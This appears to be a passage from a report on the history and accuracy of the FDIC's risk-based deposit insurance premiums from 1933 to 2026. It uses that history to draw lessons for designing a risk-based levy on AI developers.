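The assumptions about information fit AI developers well, because developers know more about their models than a regulator does and can relax their safeguards after an assessment. The assumption of competition fits less well because there are so few developers. A legislature could also deliberately charge more or less than the fair price. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a useful AI levy. But a levy that relied on developers to report their own risk would work only if the riskier ones lost something by understating it.

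*Can Risk-Based Deposit Insurance Premiums Control Moral Hazard?* (Prescott 2002) concludes that they cannot unless the insurer also has other tools, such as examinations that can uncover some of the risk, or payments that depend on how a bank's investments turn out. *State-Contingent Bank Regulation With Unobserved Action and Unobserved Characteristics* (Marshall and Prescott 2002) studies such payments in the extreme case where the regulator cannot see risk at all, only how much a bank has taken in deposits and the return it eventually earns.

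The best scheme in the model fines badly run banks for very high returns, because banks with terrible results have no money left to pay a fine (the judgment-proof problem again). Suppose a cautious portfolio always earns 5 percent, while a gamble has an even chance of earning 30 percent or losing 20 percent. The regulator can't collect from a bank that gambled and lost, but a 30 percent return also shows that a bank gambled, and that bank can pay. Well-run banks choose a different contract, which fines lower returns to deter badly run banks from choosing it.

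A developer that takes catastrophic risks and avoids a catastrophe won't necessarily earn unusual profits, so this approach is unlikely to work for AI. A levy would have to be based on some other sign of risk that appears while the developer can still pay, perhaps a serious safety incident or a failed test.

### Errors in measuring risk

Bank supervisors are better placed than the regulator in that model because they can see part of the risk, but a small mistake in estimating it can change the charge a lot. A supervisor who thought the third bank in the table had a volatility of 2 percent when it was actually 4 percent would charge it 0.3 basis points instead of 19.

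In a 1986 commentary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, James Thomson warned that systematic errors could make risk-based premiums less accurate than a flat rate. Such errors could also distort banks' behavior. If the insurer charges for risky property loans but overlooks guarantees that do not appear on the balance sheet, banks have a reason to issue more guarantees and may end up taking more risk than before. The Treasury Department foresaw a similar problem with broad asset categories, since a bank could move to the riskiest loans in each category without paying more. An AI levy that rewarded high scores on one safety test would likewise give developers a reason to raise that score while taking more of the risks the test doesn't measure.

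Much of what an insurer can measure is past damage. One FDIC proposal labeled about a fifth of banks high-risk based on their accounts from the end of 1983. According to the Treasury Department, this group included about 90 percent of the banks that failed in 1984 but only about 60 percent of those that failed in 1985. Thomson adds that charging for past results can temporarily penalize the wrong bank. A cautious bank with bad luck may pay more than a reckless one that happened to guess right about oil prices.

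The insurer's errors in measuring risk, which Flannery (1989) examines in *Pricing deposit insurance when the insurer measures risk with error*, are a good reason to combine premiums with capital rules. If the bank with 4 percent volatility had $90 of debts instead of $95, the same mistake would cost the insurer about half a basis point instead of 19. A rule that makes banks hold more capital as their assets become riskier can also remove the incentive to take risk. For this to happen, according to Hovakimian and colleagues, the extra capital must fully offset the effect of higher volatility on the value of the guarantee.

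The Treasury Department also saw reasons to keep premiums. A bank either meets a capital standard or fails it, whereas a premium can vary by degrees and account for risks that the standard leaves out. A bank that finds capital very expensive for a time can also pay a higher premium instead of raising capital immediately. For AI, the closest equivalent to a capital rule might be compulsory safeguards, which would limit the harm when a developer's levy did not match its risk.

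### Charging banks for low capital

A bank's capital is easier to observe than the risk of its loans, and the FDIC's first risk-based rates depended partly on capital. The Federal Reserve paper *The Impact of Capital-Based Regulation on Bank Risk-Taking* (Calem and Rob, 1996) tests the incentives this creates in a model fitted to American banking data for 1984 to 1993. Each year, a bank in the model divides its money between a safe asset and a risky one that usually pays more but occasionally loses a lot. The bank pays 25 basis points for insurance if its capital is at least 6 percent of assets, and 35 basis points otherwise.

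The extra 10 basis points had no appreciable effect on well-capitalized banks. In one version of the model, such a bank puts 55 percent of its assets into the risky investment and has a 78.8 percent chance of still being well capitalized a year later. Cutting the risky share to 50 percent would raise that chance by only 0.365 percentage points. For a bank with $1 billion in assets, the extra 10 basis points would come to about $940,000 a year. The cut would therefore save the bank an expected $3,400 or so in the following year's premium, but on the model's assumptions it would lower expected returns by more than $1 million.

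The Treasury Department had argued that a penalty for bad loans could deter banks in advance, because lenders would consider it when making loans. Lenders in Calem and Rob's model do consider it, but a large loss is so unlikely that the expected penalty is small. A levy that rose only after an AI developer had a serious accident could also be a weak deterrent if such accidents were rare.

The surcharge led weak banks to take more risk. Banks with capital between 0.8 and 3 percent of assets put all their money into the risky asset, compared with 5 percent without the surcharge. The surcharge used up earnings that a weak bank needed to rebuild its capital, so gambling became its best chance of recovery. Banks only slightly short of capital became a little more cautious or did not change.

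Calem and Rob report that their main results hold for surcharges of other sizes. But banks in their model can take more risk only by buying more of the same asset, and they leave open whether the results would change if banks could choose among riskier kinds of loan. *Deposit Insurance, Bank Incentives, and the Design of Regulatory Policy* (Kupiec and O'Brien, 1998) questions similar simplifications throughout the theoretical literature. Calem and Rob's model also omits many of the ways supervisors can stop a weak bank from gambling. In the 1996 version, a sufficiently strict capital requirement that rose with portfolio risk did make banks more cautious, but the revised version (Calem and Rob, 1997) reaches more pessimistic conclusions about capital rules too.

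The insurer could spare weak banks by collecting most of the surcharge later, once they had recovered. Three economists suggested this in 1985, but the Treasury Department notes that healthy banks have less reason to avoid trouble if they expect the insurer to be lenient when they get into it.

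## FDIC rate schedules from 1933 to 2026 and why the rates converged

When the FDIC began charging banks by risk in 1993, the riskiest paid 31 basis points and the safest paid 23. By 1996 the top rate was 27 basis points and the safest banks paid nothing. The spread had more than tripled, but over 90 percent of banks paid nothing, so the number of banks sharing a rate matters as much as the spread.

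The table shows the main schedules in basis points, before the FDIC adjusts a bank's rate for certain kinds of debt and deposits. Most of the figures come from Garnett and colleagues. Since 2011 the rates have applied to a larger assessment base, so a rate of 5 basis points now costs a bank more than it did in 2007.

| In force | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Spread | Banks at the low end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
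| From 1933 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 0 | All banks paid the same rate |
| 1993–1995 | 23 | 31 | 8 | Most banks paid 23 |
| 1996–2006 | 0 | 27 | 27 | 92 to 95 percent of banks paid nothing |
| 2007–2008 | 5 | 43 | 38 | About 45 percent of the best category paid 5 |
| 2009–2011 | 12 | 45 | 33 | About 25 percent of small banks in the best category paid 12 |
| 2016–2022 | 3 | 30 | 27 | A formula set each established bank's rate |
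| Since 2023 | 5 | 32 | 27 | 61 percent of banks paid 5 or less in late 2025 |

### From one rate to nine

By 1950 the fund had grown past $1 billion, banks were complaining about the size of both the fund and their bills, and the FDIC began paying rebates. These lowered the effective rate from the original flat 8.3 basis points to about 3.5 between 1950 and 1980, according to *Keeping the Promise* (2001), the FDIC's proposals for reforming the system. The rebates ended in the 1980s as bank failures mounted. In 1989 Congress set a minimum reserve ratio of 1.25 percent and a schedule of rising rates to reach it.

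Under the 1991 law that required risk-based premiums, the FDIC had to consider the kinds of assets and liabilities a bank had, how concentrated they were, and how much the fund might lose. The agency could also consider its own need for revenue.

The FDIC's first system sorted banks into nine cells, using three capital groups and three supervisory rating groups, and charged every bank in a cell the same rate. In 2001 the FDIC used failures and losses from 1984 to 1999 to estimate what banks in each cell would have had to pay to cover their expected losses over the next five years. The estimate left out any payment for bearing risk. Including one would have made premiums much higher and more volatile.

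Each cell below gives the rate in 1993, then the rate from 1996 to 2006, then the FDIC's estimate of the rate that would have covered expected losses.

| Capital | CAMELS 1 or 2 | CAMELS 3 | CAMELS 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 23 / 0 / 3.7 | 26 / 3 / 8.9 | 29 / 17 / 17.8 |
| Adequately capitalized | 26 / 3 / 10.3 | 29 / 10 / 20.7 | 30 / 24 / 50.3 |
| Less than adequately capitalized | 29 / 10 / 19.8 | 30 / 24 / 41.6 | 31 / 27 / 96.8 |

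By these estimates, the best banks in 1993 paid about six times their expected cost and the worst paid about a third of theirs. Part of the excess went to rebuilding the FDIC's fund, which earlier failures had emptied, rather than to subsidizing weak banks. But the estimated cost for the worst cell was 26 times that for the best, while the 1993 rate was only 1.35 times as high.

The later schedule brought rates closer to estimated cost for some of the weaker banks. From 1996, a well-capitalized bank with a rating of 4 or 5 paid 17 basis points, almost exactly its estimated cost. But the new schedule did not change the incentive for the typical bank. Under either schedule, a well-capitalized bank that slipped from a rating of 2 to a rating of 3 paid 3 basis points more, or $300,000 a year on $1 billion of deposits.

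### Ten years at zero

The commercial banks' insurance fund reached the 1.25 percent target at the end of May 1995. According to the FDIC's *Assessment Rate Cases and Outlook for DIF*, the agency's board cut the lowest rate to 4 basis points and then, that November, approved a schedule ranging from 0 to 27 basis points. The new schedule took effect in January 1996.

The FDIC's board had already chosen a zero rate for commercial banks when Congress passed the Deposit Insurance Funds Act in September 1996, although Garnett and colleagues attribute the rate to the Act. The Act limited the board's power to reverse that decision. As long as the fund stayed above 1.25 percent, the FDIC could not charge a well-capitalized bank unless the bank had weaknesses that were at least "moderately severe." In practice, this exempted nearly every well-capitalized bank with a rating of 1 or 2.

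Savings associations, which specialize in home loans, had a separate fund that took longer to recover. For a time, a savings association could pay 23 basis points while an equally risky bank paid nothing for the same cover. This gave institutions a reason to move deposits from one fund to the other. To fix this, Congress ordered a one-time charge of 65.7 basis points on deposits in the weaker fund. The charge brought that fund up to its target, and the best savings associations then paid nothing too. An AI levy that applied in only one country could give developers a similar reason to move.

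According to FDIC figures, more than 9,100 institutions, or 92 percent of the total, were in the cell with a zero rate at the end of 2000, and six were in the worst cell. Over the decade, about 95 percent of institutions paid nothing.

This especially benefited new banks. The FDIC treated a new bank as well capitalized at its first assessment, so most started at a zero rate and stayed there. In 2001, more than 900 banks under five years old had never paid a premium. By 2005, more than 1,100 new banks with $262 billion in deposits had paid nothing, and FDIC chairman Donald Powell told Congress that older and slower-growing banks were subsidizing them.

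The subsidy may have been large. In 2001, the FDIC estimated that covering the losses from new banks would require a premium of more than 20 basis points during their first five years. On $262 billion, 20 basis points is $524 million a year, although some of those banks would have been more than five years old by 2005.

### Attempts to widen the range

Congress passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Reform Act of 2005 in February 2006. It let the FDIC charge every bank regardless of how full the fund was. Established banks received one-time credits totaling about $4.7 billion for what they had paid in before 1996. The Act also replaced the fixed target of 1.25 percent with a range from 1.15 to 1.50 percent.

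In 2007 the FDIC merged the nine cells into four categories, combining cells whose banks had failed at similar rates. Banks in the three riskier categories paid 10, 28 and 43 basis points. Banks in the best category, the same group that had been paying zero, now paid between 5 and 7.

The FDIC placed each small bank within that range using the bank's supervisory ratings and five financial ratios, which covered capital, earnings and various measures of bad loans. A statistical model weighted each of these by how well it had predicted a downgrade to a rating of 3 or worse within a year. The FDIC would have preferred to predict failures, but too few banks had failed in the preceding years. The FDIC then scaled the results so that about 45 percent of banks in the category would pay the minimum rate and 5 percent the maximum.

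For large banks, the FDIC gave equal weight to supervisory ratings and private agencies' ratings of the banks' long-term debt. It could also raise or lower a large bank's rate by half a basis point, or $500,000 a year on $10 billion of deposits, if other evidence supported the change. In the third quarter of 2008, during the financial crisis, it adjusted the rates of 16 large banks, raising 14 of them.

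New banks went from the bottom of the range to the top. Any bank under five years old in the best category now paid 7 basis points, still about a third of what the FDIC had estimated such banks would cost.

In 2009 the FDIC raised rates for the best category to between 12 and 16 basis points. It raised the level in response to expected losses, and it widened the range from 2 basis points to 4 because the historical data it had used in 2006 supported a range of about 4. The agency had chosen 2 out of caution because it had never before charged these banks different rates.

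The 2009 rules also began to account for how much a bank's failure would cost. A bank could get a discount of up to 5 basis points for long-term unsecured debt, because its holders lose money before the FDIC does. A bank paid more if it relied heavily on secured borrowing, because secured lenders are repaid before the FDIC. Riskier banks also paid more if they had large amounts of brokered deposits, which banks raise through intermediaries. With these adjustments, rates ranged from 7 to 77.5 basis points. The top rate was the closest the FDIC has come to charging its worst banks their estimated cost.

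The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 introduced the larger assessment base. The FDIC lowered its rates to keep total revenue about the same, so the main effect was to shift premiums toward big banks, which borrow more from sources other than depositors. Banks with more than $10 billion in assets held 80 percent of the industry's assets, and their share of premiums rose from 70 percent to about 80 percent. Premiums therefore matched banks' size more closely, but the way they were adjusted for risk did not change.

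The scorecards that the FDIC introduced for large banks in 2011 did affect how it priced risk. In the main part of the scorecard, supervisory ratings count for 30 percent, a bank's ability to withstand losses on its assets for 50 percent, and its ability to withstand a loss of funding for 20 percent. A separate score estimates how much the FDIC would lose if the bank failed. The FDIC combines the two scores and converts the total into a rate. It chose measures such as the share of higher-risk assets so that a bank would pay for a risk when it took the risk, instead of when the losses arrived.

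The FDIC adopted a new formula for small banks in 2016. Hundreds of them had failed since 2008, so it could directly estimate the probability that a bank would fail within three years. One new measure, the loan mix index, weights each type of loan by banks' historical losses on it. A bank that moves into riskier lending can therefore pay more before any of its own loans go bad.

The 2016 formula eliminated risk categories for established small banks, but supervisory ratings still limit their rates. Banks rated 1 or 2 paid a starting rate between 3 and 16 basis points, and those rated 4 or 5 paid between 16 and 30. After adjustments, rates for banks of all sizes ranged from 1.5 to 40 basis points.

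### The schedule in force in 2026

In October 2022 the FDIC raised every starting rate by 2 basis points, effective the following year. BankBeat reported that the agency did this to bring the reserve ratio up to its legal minimum by September 2028. The increase produced the present range of 5 to 32 basis points for established community banks. Applying the same increase to the rest of the 2016 schedule gives an upper limit of 18 basis points for a small bank with a rating of 1 or 2, and a range of 2.5 to 42 for all banks after adjustments.

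The riskiest banks used to pay ten times the rate of the safest banks and now pay 6.4 times. The gap between the two rates is still 27 basis points, so the incentive to be careful has not changed.

The FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile* shows how banks were spread across the range in the quarter ending September 30, 2025.

| Rate paid (basis points) | Banks | Share of banks | Share of assessment base |
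|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50–5.00 | 2,683 | 61.1% | 39.1% |
| 5.01–8.00 | 1,122 | 25.6% | 53.6% |
| 8.01–12.00 | 440 | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| 12.01–17.00 | 66 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Over 17.00 | 77 | 1.8% | 0.8% |

This improves on the years when 95 percent of banks paid zero. Banks within the lowest band can pay different rates, and a bank that moves from 5 to 8 basis points owes another $300,000 a year on a base of $1 billion. Still, almost 87 percent of banks paid 8 basis points or less, and very few paid rates in the upper half of the schedule.

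The FDIC's June 2026 proposal would cut small banks' starting rates by 2 basis points. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), the board voted for it unanimously, and large banks' starting rates would fall by 1 basis point. The proposal would also raise the dividing line between small and large banks from $10 billion to $30 billion in assets, which would move 76 banks onto the small-bank formula. Comments were due by August 31, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

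The Kansas City Fed estimates that the cut would reduce established community banks' bills from $1.6 billion to $1.1 billion a year. For small banks, it would simply undo the 2023 increase. But the FDIC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Assessments Thresholds, Rate Schedules, and Adjustments* (2026) would also reward particular conduct through a discount tied to "resolution readiness," meaning how well prepared a large bank is to be wound up if it fails.

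In December 2025, the FDIC (2025) issued a rule that cut the rate of a special assessment from 3.36 to 2.97 basis points for one quarter. The assessment recovers losses from the 2023 bank failures and is separate from the risk-based schedule, which the rule did not change.

### Why the rates converged

The range of rates in 1993 was narrow largely because the FDIC needed to raise money. The 1991 law required an average rate of 23 basis points until the fund reached its target, and most banks were in the best cell. Suppose the best banks hold 90 percent of all deposits. If the FDIC charges them 15 basis points, the remaining banks have to pay 95 to bring the average up to 23. If it caps rates at 31, the best banks have to pay at least 22. Garnett and colleagues also say the lowest rate had to be high because the best banks held most of the money.

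The same constraint prevented an early attempt at finer pricing. During the rulemaking, the FDIC asked whether it should create a group with lower rates for banks that posed minimal risk, and most of the 108 letters it received on the question were in favor. But a discount for those banks would have required higher rates for all the others, including the weak ones.

If a legislature expected an AI levy to raise a fixed sum, any discount for the safest developers would raise the charges on the rest. The effect would be harsher than in deposit insurance because there are only a handful of developers, so the increase would fall on two or three of them. The problem goes away if the legislature cares about the difference between the charges and not about the total.

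The FDIC also held down the highest rates because it had long worried about pushing weak banks into failure. At the estimated rate of 96.8 basis points, a bank in the worst cell with $1 billion of deposits would have owed $9.7 million a year. In the second quarter of 2026, the average insured bank earned an annualized 1.37 percent of its assets, or $13.7 million for each $1 billion (FDIC 2026). Few banks in the worst cell could have expected to earn as much, since they were short of capital and had ratings of 4 or 5. The FDIC also thought such large premiums were hard to impose because it was a public body and the only insurer.

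This concern still influenced rates in 2007, when the FDIC set rates for the three riskier categories well below the historical cost of bank failures in those categories. But it explains only the rates at the top of the schedule. At the end of 2000, the banks in the worst cell had a combined assessment base of about $500 million. Charging them 27 basis points instead of 96.8 cost the fund roughly $3.5 million a year, a trivial amount for an industry with more than $4 trillion in assessable deposits. The undercharge would matter more in a crisis, when many more banks fall into the worst cells.

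The concern applies only partly to AI. If a levy bankrupted a reckless developer, the government would have no depositors to repay, so it would have less reason to keep the top rate down. It might still hesitate to put a large employer or a military supplier out of business.

The limit on the fund's size did the most damage to risk-based pricing. Under the law from 1996, a full fund was a reason not to charge banks, even though the fund's balance shows only whether past premiums have kept up with past failures, not how much risk a particular bank is adding now. The rebates of 1950 came from the same reluctance to let the fund grow, but premiums were flat then, so there was no risk-based incentive for the rebates to weaken.

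In 2001 the FDIC proposed to limit the fund's growth while still charging for risk. Every bank would always pay a premium based on its risk, and the FDIC would return the surplus when the fund grew too large. In one of its examples, a bank has $10 billion in assets and $6.5 billion in assessable deposits. If the bank is in the safest of three new groups, it pays a premium of about $653,000 and gets a rebate of $725,000, so it comes out slightly ahead. If it is in the riskiest group, it pays $3.92 million and gets the same rebate, so it still pays nearly $3.3 million a year more than it would in the safest group.

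The rebate has to depend on something the bank can no longer change. The FDIC wanted to base it on past contributions because a rebate based on current deposits could have paid banks to grow. This is probably the most useful idea in this history for an AI levy. A government could return all the revenue and still charge developers different amounts, as long as a developer could not increase its refund by taking more risk.

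Coarse categories also helped the rates converge. Before 1996 the FDIC could legally have divided the best of its nine cells, and it worried that putting most banks in one group would give them too little incentive. Besides the question of revenue, there was no agreement on how to divide the cell. Using private debt ratings, for instance, drew several objections, partly because rating agencies have different information and incentives from the FDIC. Most commenters also preferred to keep the nine cells.

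By 2001 the FDIC had a workable method, an illustrative scorecard that gave each bank points for its supervisory rating, capital, earnings, bad loans, funding and growth. The FDIC used it to split the banks that were paying zero into three groups. The safest group held 42.7 percent of all banks, the middle one 26.5 percent and the riskiest 23 percent. The FDIC suggested charging these groups 1, 3 and 6 basis points, but under the 1996 Act it had to charge all three nothing.

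The last cause is a preference for predictable premiums. When the FDIC chose a range of 2 basis points for 2007, it said that a narrower range would make a bank's premium easier to predict, while a wider one would distinguish better between banks but could set some banks' rates further from their true risk. It also published a spreadsheet for bankers to estimate their future rates.

There is less evidence that banks themselves demanded predictability. The letters supporting nine cells suggest that banks liked a simple system, but the clearest examples of their influence concern how much they pay. In 1950 they complained about the size of their bills, and in 2026 the community banks' trade association said it had advocated the proposed cut of 2 basis points (ICBA, *FDIC proposes reducing DIF assessments for community banks*, 2026).

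### Whether the banks were really alike

As the early estimates of fair premiums suggested, similar rates can be accurate if most banks pose about the same risk. The FDIC's research provided some evidence for this. It found that roughly the top half of small banks shared a common, minimal risk of a downgrade, and that the risk rose steadily below that point. The agency therefore charged 45 percent of the best category the minimum rate in 2007. Failure rates in the crisis that followed broadly supported the finding, since they differed little between the two safest quarters of the category but were far higher in the riskiest quarter.

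Similarity among the safest banks cannot justify charging 92 or 95 percent of banks a single rate. In 2001 the FDIC wrote that there were "large and identifiable differences" in risk among the banks paying nothing. It had a reason to stress those differences because it was trying to persuade Congress to change the law, but its estimate for new banks was more than five times its estimate for the best cell as a whole. Similarity can account for perhaps half of the clustering in those years.

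A rate schedule should charge banks more if they become riskier, even if they are all equally safe today. Between 1996 and 2006, a bank in the best cell could double its real estate lending, or grow by 40 percent in a year, and still pay nothing as long as it stayed well capitalized and kept its examiner rating of 2. Most banks also pay a low rate under the 2016 formula, but rapid growth and a riskier mix of loans can raise a bank's bill before an examiner changes its rating.

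## How well FDIC prices matched later bank failures

The FDIC has tested its rates against historical data several times by sorting banks by the rate they paid (or would have paid) and counting how many later failed. Banks in the higher-rate categories failed more often, but the differences in rates were usually far smaller than the differences in risk.

### The nine cells of 1993

For each quarter from 1985 to 2000, the FDIC calculated the share of banks in each cell of its first risk-based system that failed within the next five years. The system began in 1993, so for earlier quarters the FDIC put banks in the cells they would have occupied. Garnett and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.77 percent in the best cell and 28.84 percent in the worst, about 37 times as high. In 1993, banks in the worst cell paid a premium rate only 1.35 times the rate for the best cell.

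To turn a failure rate into a rough price, suppose that each failed bank costs the fund 10 percent of its assessment base and that failures are spread evenly over the five years. Then

implied price = (five-year failure rate ÷ 5) × 10 percent.

This gives 0.0077 ÷ 5 × 0.10 = 0.000154, or about 1.5 basis points a year, for the best cell and about 58 basis points for the worst. Each cell below shows the five-year failure rate, the implied price in basis points and the rate the FDIC charged in 1993.

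| Capital | CAMELS 1 or 2 | CAMELS 3 | CAMELS 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 0.77% / 1.5 / 23 | 2.67% / 5.3 / 26 | 6.78% / 13.6 / 29 |
| Adequately capitalized | 2.03% / 4.1 / 26 | 5.51% / 11.0 / 29 | 14.43% / 28.9 / 30 |
| Less than adequately capitalized | 2.30% / 4.6 / 29 | 7.10% / 14.2 / 30 | 28.84% / 57.7 / 31 |

On this assumption, the best banks paid about 15 times their implied price and the worst paid about half of theirs. A different loss assumption would change all the implied prices in proportion but not the ratio of 37. The FDIC's 2001 estimates, which used recorded losses instead of an assumed 10 percent, were higher in every cell but had a slightly smaller ratio.

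The failure rates also suggest that examiners' ratings predicted failure better than capital ratios did. Among well-capitalized banks, those rated 4 or 5 failed almost nine times as often as those rated 1 or 2. Among banks rated 1 or 2, undercapitalized banks failed only three times as often as well-capitalized ones. Yet in 1993 the FDIC charged a well-capitalized bank rated 4 or 5 the same 29 basis points as an undercapitalized bank rated 1 or 2. Undercapitalized banks with such good ratings were very rare, so their failure rate is a rough figure, but the pattern supports the FDIC's decision in 1992 not to rely on financial reports alone.

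These averages mostly reflect one bad period. According to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Consideration of Safety and Soundness Examination Results and Other Relevant Information* (2006), 1,838 banks and thrifts failed between 1988 and 1992, but only 55 from 1995 to 2004. The inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, found that the FDIC was still justifying its rate spreads with a study of the 1988–1992 failures. The FDIC answered that there had been too few failures since then to re-estimate the spreads.

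The same audit looked at five banks that failed between 1998 and 2003 and traced how the FDIC had classified each one in its last two years. None was in the zero-rate cell then, so the FDIC had detected some weakness in each. But a bank's rate could also fall as it neared failure. BestBank, which failed in July 1998 and cost the fund $221 million, was in cells with a rate of 24 basis points for the first two half-years, then 3, then 10. Connecticut Bank of Commerce spent three of its last four half-years in a cell with a rate of 3 basis points.

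Alleged fraud played a part in both failures, which matters because the FDIC used banks' own financial reports to assign them to capital groups. Examiners could not change a bank's group even when they disagreed with it. In early 2005, 28 banks counted as well capitalized although examiners had rated their capital 4 or 5. These banks paid 17 basis points instead of the 24 or 27 they would have paid in a lower capital group. An AI levy that relied on developers' own test results would need to let an outside assessor overrule those results.

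### The 2007 categories in the financial crisis

The FDIC designed its four categories of 2007 using data up to 2005. The failures in the financial crisis came later, so they provide a fairer test of the categories than the 1985 to 2000 test. The table gives five-year failure rates for banks in each category between 2007 and 2012, with the implied price under the same 10 percent assumption.

| Category | Five-year failure rate | Implied price (basis points) | Rate in 2007–2008 (basis points) |
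|---|---|---|---|
| I, safest quarter | 0.51% | 1.0 | 5–7 for the whole category |
| I, second quarter | 0.83% | 1.7 | |
| I, third quarter | 1.99% | 4.0 | |
| I, riskiest quarter | 4.57% | 9.1 | |
| II | 4.82% | 9.6 | 10 |
| III | 13.09% | 26.2 | 28 |
| IV | 60.60% | 121.2 | 43 |

The FDIC had ranked the banks within the best category accurately by risk. The riskiest quarter failed nine times as often as the safest quarter, but paid at most 2 basis points more. On $1 billion of deposits, the difference was no more than $200,000 a year, compared with about $810,000 at the implied prices. The riskiest quarter also failed almost as often as banks in category II, which paid 10 basis points.

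The rates for categories II and III look almost exactly right, but that depends on the assumed loss of 10 percent. The FDIC thought the rates were well below the historical cost of failures, presumably because its losses had been larger than 10 percent.

The 60.60 percent figure makes FDIC prices look better at forecasting failures than they were. Many of the quarters in the sample fell in the middle of the crisis, and a bank that spent a year in category IV before failing counts four times. Some of the match is also automatic, because low capital put banks in category IV and regulators have to close a bank whose capital falls too far.

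### Accuracy ratios for small banks

When the FDIC replaced its small-bank formula in 2016, it compared the old and new methods using a statistic called the accuracy ratio. To calculate it, the FDIC ranks all banks from riskiest to safest under a pricing method. It then plots a curve showing what share of the failures over the next three years came from the riskiest 10 percent of banks, the riskiest 20 percent and so on.

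A random ranking produces a straight line, since the riskiest 30 percent of banks would include about 30 percent of the failures. If a fifth of all banks fail, a perfect ranking puts every failure in the riskiest 20 percent. The accuracy ratio is

(area between the method's curve and the random line) ÷ (area between the perfect curve and the random line).

The accuracy ratio is 0 for a method no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Equivalently, if we pick one failed bank and one surviving bank at random, a method with an accuracy ratio of A has a (1 + A)/2 chance of ranking the failed bank as riskier, with ties settled by a coin toss.

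| Ranking at the end of | Failures in | Old method | 2016 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2007–2009 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 2007 | 2008–2010 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 2008 | 2009–2011 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 2009 | 2010–2012 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 2010 | 2011–2013 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 2011 | 2012–2014 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Given one bank that later failed and one that didn't, the FDIC's old pricing method would have correctly identified the failing bank about 67% of the time at the end of 2006, compared with 50% for random guessing. Four years later, it would have been right 97% of the time. By then, bad loans were showing up in banks' accounts, and examiners had downgraded many of the banks that held them. A method that works well only at that stage can divide the cost of a crisis fairly, but it is too late to discourage the lending that caused it.

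The 2016 method looks much better for 2006, ranking 85 pairs in 100 correctly. But the FDIC estimated it from bank data through 2011 and failures through 2014, which include the failures used to test it here. The old method had no such advantage, because the FDIC introduced it in 2007 and last revised it in early 2009, before most of the crisis failures. The 2016 method's score of 0.70 therefore shows how well a well-chosen formula could have done with hindsight. Few small banks have failed since 2016, so there has been little new data to test the method on.

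An accuracy ratio also measures only how well the banks were ranked by risk. If the FDIC ranked every bank perfectly but charged the safest 5.0 basis points and the riskiest 5.1, its method would still score 1. The ratio also gives every bank equal weight, so rating a failed bank as safe lowers the score by the same amount whether the bank had $100 million or $100 billion in assets.

### Large banks and the expert ranking

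Too few large banks failed in the crisis for the FDIC to estimate their chance of failure in this way. For the 2011 scorecards it instead used what it called the expert judgment ranking. FDIC staff ranked the large banks by risk as of the end of 2009, relying mainly on the agency's monitoring program for such banks. They ranked banks that had failed or received significant government support in 2008 or 2009 as the riskiest. The FDIC then looked for financial measures that would have predicted this ranking three years earlier.

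By that standard, the scorecard was a clear improvement. Garnett and colleagues report that its measures, using 2006 data, would have predicted the 2009 ranking more than twice as well as the measures the FDIC had been using. The scorecard's measures also predicted better over one, two and four years.

The FDIC chose the measures because they fitted a target that was partly its own opinion, formed after the worst of the crisis. It also tested whether the same measures predicted which large banks had failed or needed significant support, and they generally did. That makes the ranking more believable, but both tests used the same crisis, so a bank that got into trouble in some other way could still get a good score.

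### The failures of 2023

Three large banks failed in the spring of 2023, and examiners had rated all of them well until shortly before. First Republic had an overall CAMELS rating of 2 from 2018 until it failed in May, according to Reg Report's *First Republic Bank was rated 2 throughout four years leading up to* (2023). Its rating for liquidity, the ability to meet withdrawals, even improved to 1 in 2021.

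Signature Bank also had an overall rating of 2 as late as the day before it failed, according to The Star's *Signature Bank oversight hampered by lack of staff* (2023). The FDIC itself supervised Signature and had been raising concerns about its liquidity since 2018. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Signature Bank of New York* (2023) found that the bank had 49 open supervisory recommendations when it failed, and that the FDIC had missed several chances to lower its management rating. Although examiners had found many of the bank's problems, the ratings that feed into its premium did not change until the last day.

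Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was the only one of the three banks downgraded well before it failed. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco lowered its overall rating from 2 to 3 in June 2022, according to the GAO, Congress's audit agency. SVB received the letter announcing the new rating that August, seven months before it failed. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* notes that examiners had pointed out weaknesses in how SVB managed liquidity and interest rate risk as early as March 2019 but had not reflected them in its ratings.

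SVB's premiums are not public, but their range can be estimated. Large banks' starting rates ran from 3 to 30 basis points in 2022. SVB Financial Group's *Form 8-K* (2023) gives average total assets of $216 billion for that year, which implies an assessment base of roughly $200 billion. At those rates, SVB's annual bill before adjustments was between about $60 million and $600 million. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Deal for failed Silicon Valley carries record estimated cost to FDIC* (2023) reports a first estimate of $20 billion for the failure's cost to the FDIC, or 12 percent of the assets of the temporary bank that took SVB over. At the lowest rate, SVB would have needed about 333 years to pay that much.

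Silicon Valley Bank probably paid a rate near the low end of the FDIC's range. Kupiec (2023), in *Supervisory Lessons from the SVB Failure*, told a Senate subcommittee that the FDIC's scorecard did not seem to account for the risks that caused the bank to fail. Kupiec, who once managed the economists running the FDIC's early warning models, pointed to two such risks.

SVB depended on depositors with more than the insured limit, who had good reason to run. Their accounts made up more than 96 percent of its domestic deposits. The FDIC charges large banks more for brokered deposits and for large time deposits, which customers commit for a fixed period, but most of SVB's deposits were neither. In its monitoring reports on Signature Bank, the FDIC classed uninsured deposits as unstable funding, but according to Kupiec, it did not use this measure when setting the price of insurance.

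The other was interest rate risk. SVB had put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lost value when rates rose in 2022. By the end of the year it had unrealized losses of $15.2 billion on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, compared with nearly $17 billion of capital. The rules let it leave those losses out of its capital ratios, so it still counted as well capitalized. Its public quarterly reports showed all of this.

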